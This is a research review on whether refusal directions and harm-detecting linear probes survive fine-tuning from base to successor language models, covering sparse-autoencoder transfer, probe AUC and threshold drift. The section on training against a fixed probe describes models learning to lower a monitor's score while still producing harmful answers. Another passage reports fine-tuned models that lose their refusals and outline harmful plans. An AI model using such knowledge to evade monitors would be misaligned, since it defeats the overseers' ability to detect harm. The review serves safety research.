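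Later measurements are mostly lower, so the figure of 48% is not typical of base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports almost no refusals from the base checkpoints it tested.

### Does the refusal direction survive safety training?

Du and colleagues also compared refusal directions in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and Meta's final chat model. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the other two (1 for matching directions, 0 for unrelated ones). Adding the chat model's own direction to its activations made it refuse all of 100 harmless prompts, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. They also found limited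 transfer in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models in which the 2024 team had reported a shared mechanism.

Training does not change every direction this much. A direction for truthfulness, computed from true and false statements, changed little. Truthfulness probes from the base model were about as accurate on the final model as the final model's own probes, differing by less than four percentage points on all six test sets.

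The two results on refusal are compatible because the 2024 team moved directions from chat models to base models, while Du and colleagues moved them from base to chat. Transfer can work only one way even when the same entry of an activation triggers refusal in both models. Suppose that one entry registers a violent topic and another triggers refusal. Harmful prompts might differ from harmless ones by (10, 1) in the base model and by (2, 9) in the chat model, which gives the two directions a cosine similarity of only 0.31. Adding the chat direction to the base model raises the refusal entry by 9, which may be enough to make the model refuse, but adding the base direction to the chat model raises that entry by only 1.

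Low similarity is thus weak evidence for a new mechanism. Du and colleagues also found that the base model's direction made the supervised version of Llama refuse 85 of the 100 harmless prompts, a result that fits reuse better than their general conclusion does.

The OLMo models allow a finer comparison because their developer has released checkpoints from successive stages of training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tests one such series on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of them, and the direction computed from it had almost no effect on refusal. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every prompt and had a working refusal direction. That direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's through the next two stages, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning (which rewards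 good outputs). However, its effect on refusal grew after supervised fine-tuning.

Refusal is therefore more likely to carry over when a developer trains an existing chat model further than when the developer starts again from the base model. Later training stages may still change how a model handles harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds that alignment training in OLMo 3 7B first adds a refusal gate and then more deeply separates the production of harmful text from other abilities.

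### Recognising harm without refusing

A base model that never refuses may still recognise harm. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, introducing safety material at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all. The material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refused requests and, in some runs, harmful text with a special marker inserted. Models given none of this material saw only text already rated safe.

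The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes did this better the earlier the safety material had entered training. The effect was slight without the markers and clearer with them. It persisted after every model received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, so a chat model's representation of harm depends partly on its base model.

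This is some of the best evidence for inheritance because the researchers changed pretraining and kept the later training the same. However, an earlier start also meant more safety material, so timing and quantity changed together. The probes also classified web text rather than requests, so a model could do well on this test without recognising a politely worded request for something dangerous.

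Safety training could build on an existing representation of harm with small changes. Earlier work cited in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* found that safety fine-tuning makes minimal changes to a model's weights, and that these changes cause the activations for safe and unsafe inputs to form separate clusters.

### Reading a chat model with its base model's dictionary

Researchers can test many concepts at once by training a sparse autoencoder on the base model and applying it unchanged to the chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, who also reported the refusal rates of 48% and 90%, did this for three pairs of models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024). They replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. A score of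 100% means it became no worse, and 0% means it became as bad as when the activations are replaced with zeros.

The base dictionary scored 98.9% on Mistral 7B's chat model and 97.6% on Qwen 1.5 0.5B's. On Gemma v1 2B it scored only 25%, although a dictionary trained on that chat model scored 99%. The researchers attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between Gemma's base and chat weights. They also had to exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which were under 1% of the total. For Mistral, they could fix this by training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one.

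A base model's dictionary can score well on the chat model and still miss new concepts. In Qwen's chat model, the base dictionary explained 59% of the variation in the activations, while the chat model's own dictionary explained 76%. The part that the base dictionary missed barely affected the prediction of ordinary web text, but it could contain something that matters only for harmful requests. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, from the same team, reports that dictionaries trained on the Qwen chat model with web text could not build the refusal direction from a few interpretable latents, while dictionaries trained with chat data did better. A dictionary may therefore lack a concept of refusal because it was trained on the wrong text, even if the model has the concept.

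### Feature drift

If the old dictionary still works, the new behaviour needs another explanation. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) propose that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing latents activate, which they call feature drift. They tested this on six pairs of base and chat models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The smallest was Gemma 2 2B, and the others had 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each base model, they trained dictionaries at three depths, each with 65,536 latents, of which 100 fire at a time.

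The dictionaries left about 7 to 8% more of the variation unexplained on chat models reading chats than on base models reading web text. Most of this increase came from the change in text. Switching the base model from web text to chats added about 5%, and then replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Qwen2.5 showed almost no increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

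Galichin and colleagues tested whether the dictionaries transfer only because fine-tuning leaves the activations almost unchanged. They gave both models the same text and kept only the tokens on which the models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13 to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios.

The *explained ratio* compares the dictionary's error with the distance between the two models:

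ER = MSE(h(chat), ĥ(chat)) / MSE(h(chat), h(base))

MSE is the mean squared error, and ĥ(chat) here is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. If the MSE between the two models' activations is 10 and the reconstruction's MSE is 5, the ratio is 0.5. A value below 1 means the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary captures something specific to the chat model. Galichin and colleagues found values from 0.3 to 0.7.

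The *intersection ratio* is the Jaccard overlap between the latents that fire in the two models:

IR = |F(base) ∩ F(chat)| / |F(base) ∪ F(chat)|

Here F is the set of active latents. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 latents are active in each model, the models share about 67 at a ratio of 0.5 and about 18 at 0.1. The base dictionary can thus describe the chat model's activations, but with a different selection of latents.

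These ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers chose tokens on which the activations differed, so some drop in overlap was inevitable. They did not compare the overlap they found with the overlap between equally distant activations inside a single model. A low explained ratio also doesn't rule out a new concept, because a sum of many old directions can approximate a new one.

#### The latents that respond to harm

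The researchers' case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more direct. They computed the chat model's refusal direction as a difference of means. Then they ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and ranked the base dictionary's latents by how much more strongly they fired on the harmful ones. They did this separately for the base and chat models, and tried to rebuild the refusal direction from the top latents on each list. The table gives the cosine similarity between the rebuilt direction and the real one:

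| Number of latents | Chosen from chat model | Chosen from base model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the top 64 latents appeared on both lists, a Jaccard overlap of 0.04. Adding the direction rebuilt from the chat model's list made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts, while adding the one rebuilt from the base model's list made it refuse fewer than 5%. Suppressing the directions gave a similar contrast, with the chat list's direction working about as well as the original direction.

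If these results are right, safety training preserves the model's latent directions, including those the chat model uses for harm, but changes which ones respond most to harmful instructions. A monitor built from the base model's 64 harm latents would include only five of the chat model's harm latents. A notion of harm therefore carries over only if the successor inherits the directions and uses the same ones for the same requests.

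Part of the mismatch may come from the set-up, since different prompt formats could change which latents fire even without any training. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the last marker of its chat template, where much of the chat-specific processing takes place, but read the base model at an ordinary line break. The study also covers refusal in only one model. Because the similarity is 0.51, the 64 chat latents account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest may lie in other old latents or in a direction missing from the dictionary. The experiment shows that drift contributes to refusal, but it does not rule out a contribution from safety training.

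### Following a fixed dictionary through training

Two 2026 studies applied the same dictionary to a series of checkpoints, which shows how the change builds up. One of the four tasks in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* was safety training of Gemma 3 1B's chat model on 2,000 examples of harmful requests. The researcher applied the dictionary again after every 400 examples. The results after all 2,000 were:

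| Layer | Similarity of activations | Similarity of latents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.998 | 0.898 |
| 13 | 0.996 | 0.883 |
| 22 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Activations can stay almost parallel while the latents change, because a large shared component keeps the cosine similarity high even when a smaller component changes. For example, if training turns the activation (10, 1) into (10, −1), the cosine similarity between the two is 0.98, but a latent that is active only when the second entry is positive switches off. At layer 22, most of the change came early, and the latents' similarity had already fallen to 0.762 after 400 examples.

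The study concludes that safety training, unlike training on other tasks, mainly changes early layers. It bases this on the number of latents that switched on or off, which was 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten latents for each unusual direction of change, so these counts represent three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The table shows the largest change at layer 22, which suggests the opposite conclusion. Only 2 of the 30 latents at layer 7, and none of the 10 at layer 22, had descriptions related to safety. The others concerned reasoning, formatting and unrelated trivia, among other things, so safety training may work through latents that nobody would think to monitor. Because the starting model was already a chat model, the experiment shows how a notion of harm might change in a successor, not where it first came from.

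The second study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), followed Qwen2.5-1.5B's chat model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers trained one dictionary on activations from all checkpoints, so it could include directions that appeared only late in training. The active latents changed gradually and only a little. Their overlap with those of the starting model fell from 1 to 0.716, and most of the large shifts involved about ten latents. The latents that strengthened responded mainly to formatting, such as step breaks and the marks around an answer. Adding their directions to the starting model reproduced most of the measured gain in accuracy, largely because the model then presented its answers in the required form.

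That is evidence for reuse, but the reward was for mathematics. Rewarding refusals would put more pressure on the latents that respond to harm, and could shift them further.

### What would decide between the two views

Fine-tuning may instead add new concepts. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same base models on the same mathematical data with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In their crosscoders, supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised latents, while reinforcement learning changed less. If safety training behaves the same way, new concepts would most likely come from its supervised stage. However, most latents were still shared, and the crosscoders used the length penalty that can make old concepts look new.

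Studies of other skills more often find reuse. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reviews some of these studies, including one in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking entities in a text, and another in which preference training left an ability in place but bypassed it.

Different methods give different results for refusal, even on the same models. Galichin and colleagues explain refusal in Gemma 2 2B largely with the base model's latents, while Minder and colleagues found chat-only refusal latents in the same pair of models, using a crosscoder designed to avoid the sparsity penalty's artefacts. Each method is biased towards one answer, because a frozen base dictionary contains only the base model's latents and a crosscoder can misidentify an old direction in a new context as a new one.

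A dictionary trained on all checkpoints together would test both views more fairly. Researchers could apply one to a series such as OLMo's, from the base model to the final chat model, and check when the final model's harm latents first became active. To count as new, a latent would have to stay inactive in the base model on novels, court reports and moderation rules as well as on harmful requests. The result should also hold across several dictionaries trained with different random seeds, because latents vary with the seed. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, the type of dictionary that Galichin and colleagues used is among the more sensitive to the seed, so their count of 5 in 64 might change with another run.

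A more useful experiment for developers would be to repeat safety training several times from one base model, with different seeds and examples, and compare which latents each chat model uses for harm. Even if safety training reuses the base model's latents, each run could reuse different ones, and successors that share all their latents could still react to different requests. A new successor should recover much the same notion of harm if every run uses the same latents.

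## Does a harm detector built on one model work on its successors?

The dictionary experiments show that a successor may use different latents for harm, but they don't show whether a detector built on the old model would still work. The direct test is to train a probe on the old model, apply it unchanged to the new one and check whether it still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that linear probes can detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Most of the remaining work is in preparing the probes. If old probes fail on new models, developers have to collect labelled prompts, run them through the new model and fit new probe weights at every release.

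### One probe and two successors in four families

Tsatsos ran this test on four base models: Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. Each has two successors that started from its weights, a chat model from the base model's developer and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

The probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Before fitting it, Tsatsos rescaled each entry of the activations using its mean and standard deviation in the base model. Tsatsos then applied the same rescaling and weights to the successors' activations, without refitting either.

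The training data were XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, which come in matched types. "How can I kill a Python process?", for example, has "How can I kill a person?" as a counterpart. A probe could score well by recognising a type of question it had met in training, so Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with a safe type and its unsafe counterpart. The probe trained on seven groups and faced the eighth as a test, with each group taking its turn. The table shows the average results, along with the angle between the harm directions of the base model and its successor:

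| Base model | AUC on base model | Change, distilled | Angle, distilled | Change, chat | Angle, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

Probes trained on the base models did about as well on the successors as on the base models, and slightly better in five of eight cases. The successors seem to separate the two classes a little more clearly. Probes trained on the successors beat the base models' own probes in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052.

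Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark that was not in the probes' training data. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are harmless, and 655 toxic ones. On these prompts, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, rising for all four chat models and two of the four distilled ones.

The eight XSTest tests are not independent, because any two share six of their seven training groups. Even the intervals that ignore this overlap include losses of up to 0.045. Tsatsos therefore claims similar, not equal, accuracy.

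The result also covers a narrow range of models. All four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 families, and all four distilled models were made with the same method. Tsatsos fed the chat models raw prompts, without their usual format. The study did not measure behaviour, so it shows that the representation of harm survived but not whether the successors still act on it.

An earlier run included models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of their base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left them out because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

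Probes for other properties also carry over from base to chat models, though less reliably. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that chat models tend to decline, such as requests for contentious statistics about countries or occupations. They trained probes on base models' activations to predict the number each base model would give. These probes often also predicted the answers that the chat models refused to give. They worked well for countries but much worse for political figures and invented names, where probes trained on the chat model often did poorly too. The probes predict a model's answer, not whether the model represents the question as harmful.

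### Does the angle matter?

Across the eight successors, the rotation angle was a poor guide to the probe's performance. In one case, the probe lost only 0.011 in AUC despite a seemingly large rotation of 35°. The four distilled models had rotations of 30° to 35° and AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010. The two smallest rotations, both about 17°, came with AUC changes of +0.027 and +0.006.

Distillation also seems to rotate directions in general. Tsatsos computed 38 control directions from labels that have nothing to do with safety. For 35 of them, the label was whether a prompt belonged to a particular set of four of the eight XSTest groups (there are 35 ways to divide eight groups into two sets of four). The other three labels were whether the prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median.

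In three families, the harm direction rotated slightly more than any of the 35 group directions, and in the mathematics model it rotated less than all of them. These margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the harm direction in every family. The rotation is therefore not evidence that distillation affected the concept of harm in particular.

An angle also depends on the scale of the entries, because a few entries in a language model's activations are very large and can dominate a cosine. Without rescaling, the cosine for the mathematics model and its distilled successor varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos used. The angles in the table come from activations divided by the base model's standard deviations, which gave stable results.

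### Why a rotated direction need not break a probe

A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's weights. Suppose activations have two entries. In the base model, harmful prompts are on average 4 units higher than harmless ones in the first entry and no different in the second. The harm direction is (4, 0), and a probe trained on this model uses only the first entry. In the successor, the harm direction is (4, 2.8), a rotation of 35°. Harmful prompts still score 4 units higher on average on the old probe. If the scores within each class are as spread out as before, the AUC is the same.

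The old probe is worse only compared with a new one. The two classes are now √(4² + 2.8²), or 4.88, units apart. A probe trained on the successor can use that whole distance, while the old probe uses 4 units of it, or 82% (the cosine of 35°).

This suggests a prediction that Tsatsos could test. If each class is spread equally in every direction, and the old probe does worse than a new one only because the harm direction has rotated by an angle θ, then the old probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the classes that a new probe would find.

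Testing this requires converting AUC into separation. Assume that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the scores of harmful prompts have the same standard deviation but a mean that is higher by d′σ. The separation, d′, is then the distance between the classes in standard deviations. AUC is the probability that a random harmful score minus a random harmless one is above zero. This difference has mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, since the two variances add up to 2σ². It follows that

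AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the separation gives

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

For the distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B, the old probe had an AUC of 0.897 and a probe trained on the successor had 0.930:

| | AUC | Φ⁻¹(AUC) | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe | 0.897 | 1.265 | 1.79 |
| New probe | 0.930 | 1.476 | 2.09 |

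The old probe kept 1.79/2.09, or about 86%, of the separation. The harm direction had rotated by 35.1°, and the cosine of that angle is 0.82, so the predicted share was 82%. Tsatsos calculated the share for each of the eight test groups and averaged the results, which gave 88%. The gap between prediction and measurement makes little difference to the AUC, which would have been 0.886 instead of 0.897 if the share had been exactly 82%.

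The old probes also kept more than predicted in the other three distilled models, with shares of 92%, 95% and 98% against predictions of 82% to 86%. One explanation is that the clouds are not round. If the standard deviation in the two-entry example is 2 in the first entry and 4 in the second, the second entry indicates harm less reliably, and a new probe gains little from it. The new probe's separation is √((4/2)² + (2.8/4)²), or 2.12. The old probe's is 2, so it keeps 94% of that separation despite the rotation.

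This evidence is weak. The interval around Llama's 88% extends 19 percentage points either way and easily includes 82%. The main support for the pattern is that four model families agree, and the chat models did not show it consistently. Tsatsos calls it exploratory. The practical advice is better supported. To find out whether an old probe works on a new model, one should test it on that model rather than infer the answer from an angle.

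### What do the probes read?

A probe could also work on a successor model simply because it mainly responds to alarming vocabulary. A prompt contains the same words whichever model processes it, so such a probe will work on almost any successor, including one that has lost any deeper notion of harm.

Tsatsos checked this by training classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, scored 0.15 to 0.20 lower in AUC than the probes on XSTest. On OR-Bench, it scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, a margin of 0.03 to 0.20. The smallest margin, for Llama, may be due to chance.

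A working filter also needs a threshold. A logistic regression has a natural one at a score of zero, where it gives a prompt even odds of being unsafe. The table shows what the base models' probes flagged at that threshold among OR-Bench's prompts and 500 ordinary instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy. The last column shows how many toxic prompts they caught at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts:

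| Base model | Toxic | Harmless but alarming | Ordinary | Toxic, at the XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 67% | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 35% | 1% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 42% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81% | 29% | 0% | 34% |

The probes almost never flagged ordinary requests, but they flagged about a third of harmless requests that sound harmful. On the distilled models, this share rose to between 38% and 68%. The transferred probes therefore respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. The last column shows that a threshold chosen on one dataset can be useless on another, because OR-Bench's toxic prompts score lower than XSTest's unsafe ones.

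Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) were more critical of such probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the activations of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases mostly exceeded 95%. The probes did far worse on harmful prompts from other datasets. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B recognised 29% of the prompts in one such set and 42% in another.

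The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes had apparently learned how harmful prompts are usually phrased, because their harmless training examples came from general instruction collections written in a different style.

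The models may still have a better notion of harm than the probes detect. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered with 96.5% to 100% accuracy, although these were the original prompts, not the rewritten ones. The study's accuracy figures for new datasets also combine two kinds of failure. A probe may rank harmful prompts no higher than harmless ones, or it may rank them correctly but score every prompt below the old threshold. Tsatsos's probes caught as few as 19% of toxic prompts at the XSTest threshold but still ranked the two classes well above chance, so the thresholds may explain some of the collapse in accuracy.

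The choice of training prompts therefore affects what we can conclude from a successful transfer. XSTest includes alarming words in both safe and harmful prompts, so it gives better evidence that a probe has learned a notion of harm than a dataset whose harmful prompts have a distinctive style. Wang and colleagues found the same failure in base and chat models. On one unfamiliar dataset, the probe for Llama's base model was 47% accurate and the one for its chat model was 42% accurate. Retraining a probe on a successor would not fix a weakness that comes from the prompts. Input length is also a problem. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs generalized poorly from short inputs to long ones.

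### When fine-tuning does spoil a probe

Duan's results look much worse for reuse. The study updated two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made 2,520 comparisons across four kinds of probe, twelve updates, six layers and five training samples. Updates that only stored the weights with less precision reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of comparisons. The other updates, which fine-tuned the model through small add-ons to its weights, did so in 43% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method.

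The harmfulness probes showed a drop of this size in 36% of all comparisons. Compression can account for only a few of these drops, so about half of the harmfulness comparisons after fine-tuning must have shown one. The fine-tuning updates were far smaller than DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 examples, which makes the contrast with Tsatsos's results puzzling.

The test prompts explain part of it. One of Duan's four probes also used XSTest, and it was the most stable, with large drops in only 8% of comparisons. But that probe started from a median AUC of 0.993, where AUC is insensitive to changes in separation. By the formula above, a fall from 0.993 to 0.943 removes 36% of the separation, while the same 0.05 fall from 0.946, the harmfulness probes' median, removes only 22%. Probes are not always stable on XSTest, either. Shire and Kim cite a study by Bakker and Louizos in which standard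 probes lost an average of 5 to 10 points of AUC on XSTest after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of refusals.

The choice of layer and token may matter more. Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked a layer where the probe worked well on the old model, whereas Duan's figures cover six fixed layers. In Shire and Kim's main comparisons, AUC hardly changed at the chosen layer but fell by as much as 0.106 at other layers. Duan read only the last token of the formatted prompt, while the other two studies averaged over several tokens. When Shire and Kim tried the last position instead, the AUC loss reached 0.048 in one comparison. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, and Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the gap between their fine-tuning results and Duan's.

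The damage is mostly repairable. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases that Duan checked. Repairs may not even require new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering half of the loss or reaching an AUC above 0.70. The harmfulness probes returned to an AUC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tries a similar mapping between separately trained models.

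### Resetting the threshold

A probe that keeps its AUC after a model update may still need a new threshold. In nine of Shire and Kim's ten main comparisons that started from a base model, the share of harmless prompts flagged at the old threshold at least doubled after the update. When Mistral's first 7B base model became a chat model, the probe at one middle layer flagged 48% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 5%.

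The detector can also err in the other direction, by missing more harmful prompts. Between the first and second versions of Mistral's 7B chat model, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who checked only AUC would not have known that the detector now missed most harmful prompts.

Training on safety data may cause larger shifts than other training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral's base model on two safety datasets and on one of general instructions. On a logarithmic scale, the safety data moved the false-alarm rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general instructions did. The scores of harmless prompts shifted towards the harmful side of the probe. They trained on each dataset only once, so the exact ratio could change with another seed.

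Resetting the detector's threshold corrects the false-alarm rate with little effort. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the new threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. In all nine comparisons from the first phase of their study, this brought the false-alarm rate to within about 2% of its target. A new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, which fell from 40% to 35% in the worst-affected Mistral comparison. Mapping the activations back to the old model, as Duan did, was no substitute for resetting the threshold. With one of two fitting methods, it left the false-alarm rate too high or too low by a factor of at least 1.5 in every case.

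### Training against a fixed probe

In the comparisons so far, the successor's training did not involve the probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines what happens when a developer uses the probe as the training signal. The researchers took two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral's 7B chat model and a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, then fine-tuned the models to produce answers the probe would score as harmless.

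When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to lower its score without becoming safe. The training loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40. Plots of the activations show that harmful and harmless answers moved together in the direction that lowers the probe's score, until the harmful ones had crossed the old boundary. New linear probes trained on the resulting models could still separate the two classes, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models.

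This kind of shift resembles the threshold errors that Shire and Kim found after ordinary updates, but here the model was trained to move the scores across the threshold. A developer who trains a successor against an older monitor should not treat the absence of flags from that monitor as evidence that the successor is safe.

When the researchers instead kept updating the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90° and the models became much less harmful. The models seldom refused outright, but often gave garbled text or answered harmful requests as if they were about something harmless. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, the retrained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken and peppers.

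New probes could still separate harmful from harmless answers after this training, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and the researchers conclude that the concept of harm remains readable. In another harmless recipe from the retrained Llama model, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that had only learned the word would also score it highly. A text-only baseline, like the one Tsatsos used, would help to distinguish detecting the concept from recognizing the word.

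## Can a retrained model still recognise harm but stop refusing?

Llama-3.1-8B's chat model refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After further training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it starts to outline a plan, although nothing in those examples suggests that robbing a bank is acceptable. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports this case and considers two explanations. The training may have erased the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or it may have left the distinction in place but weakened its effect on refusal. Refusal rates would fall in both cases, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

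The usual refusal direction doesn't settle the question either, because the harmful prompts used to find it are mostly also ones a chat model refuses. Arditi and colleagues increased the overlap between harm and refusal in their validation and test sets. They used the probabilities of an answer's first token, such as the "I" in "I cannot", to estimate whether the model would refuse each prompt. They then removed harmful prompts it would probably answer and harmless ones it would probably refuse.

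### Where harm and refusal separate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the exceptions: harmful requests that a chat model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read activations at two positions. One was the last token of the user's request, and the other was the last token of the chat template, just before the model's answer. At each position, they checked whether the exceptions lay closer to the refused harmful requests or to the answered harmless ones:

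| Request | Model's response | Closer group at the request's last token | Closer group at the template's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Answers | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless | Refuses | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations tended to group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by whether the model refused at the end of the template. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gives a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions.

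Adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone don't show that the directions play different roles. The researchers therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it could not. Their slides give two examples:

| Request | No change | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
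| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No (direction added) |

The refusal direction's effect on the cake request is hard to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that pushing the model towards refusal might make more likely. The bomb request is more informative. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have supported the answer "Certainly". Instead, it changed the answer to "No", which here means that the request is harmless.

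A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by making words that express refusal more likely, and left open whether the models have a broader concept of declining. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two directions differ more strongly than the claim that the second one represents a decision to refuse.

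Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal representation of harm barely changed. They built a detector from that representation. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

### What harmless fine-tuning changes

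Cao and colleagues tested whether recognition also survives when the new training data are harmless. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets each, using three random seeds per dataset, which produced 120 models. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, Code-Alpaca contains programming tasks, GSM8K contains mathematical word problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Each run used 1,600 examples and LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. They made another 18 models by retraining all the weights of two of the original models on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca.

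The researchers gave each model 288 harmful requests and had a language model judge whether the answers complied. A second judge agreed on 98.1% of the answers. In 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which they counted as weakened refusal.

The researchers measured recognition by training linear probes on each original chat model and applying them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They placed some probes at the last token of the request and others at the last token of the template. Because AUCs were close to 1 at both positions, they instead compared d′, the separation between the two classes. They define *retention* as the share of the original d′ that remains after fine-tuning.

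The table gives the ranges for each model. "Weakened" and "intact" refer to whether refusal weakened under the 10-point rule:

| Original model | Compliance before | Compliance after, weakened | Retention at template, intact | Retention at template, weakened | Retention at request, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 34–59% | 0.89–1.02 | 0.27–0.34 | 1.00–1.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 23–34% | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 | 1.01–1.03 |
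| Ministral-8B | 24% | 46–92% | 0.69–0.96 | 0.44–0.49 | 1.00–1.07 |
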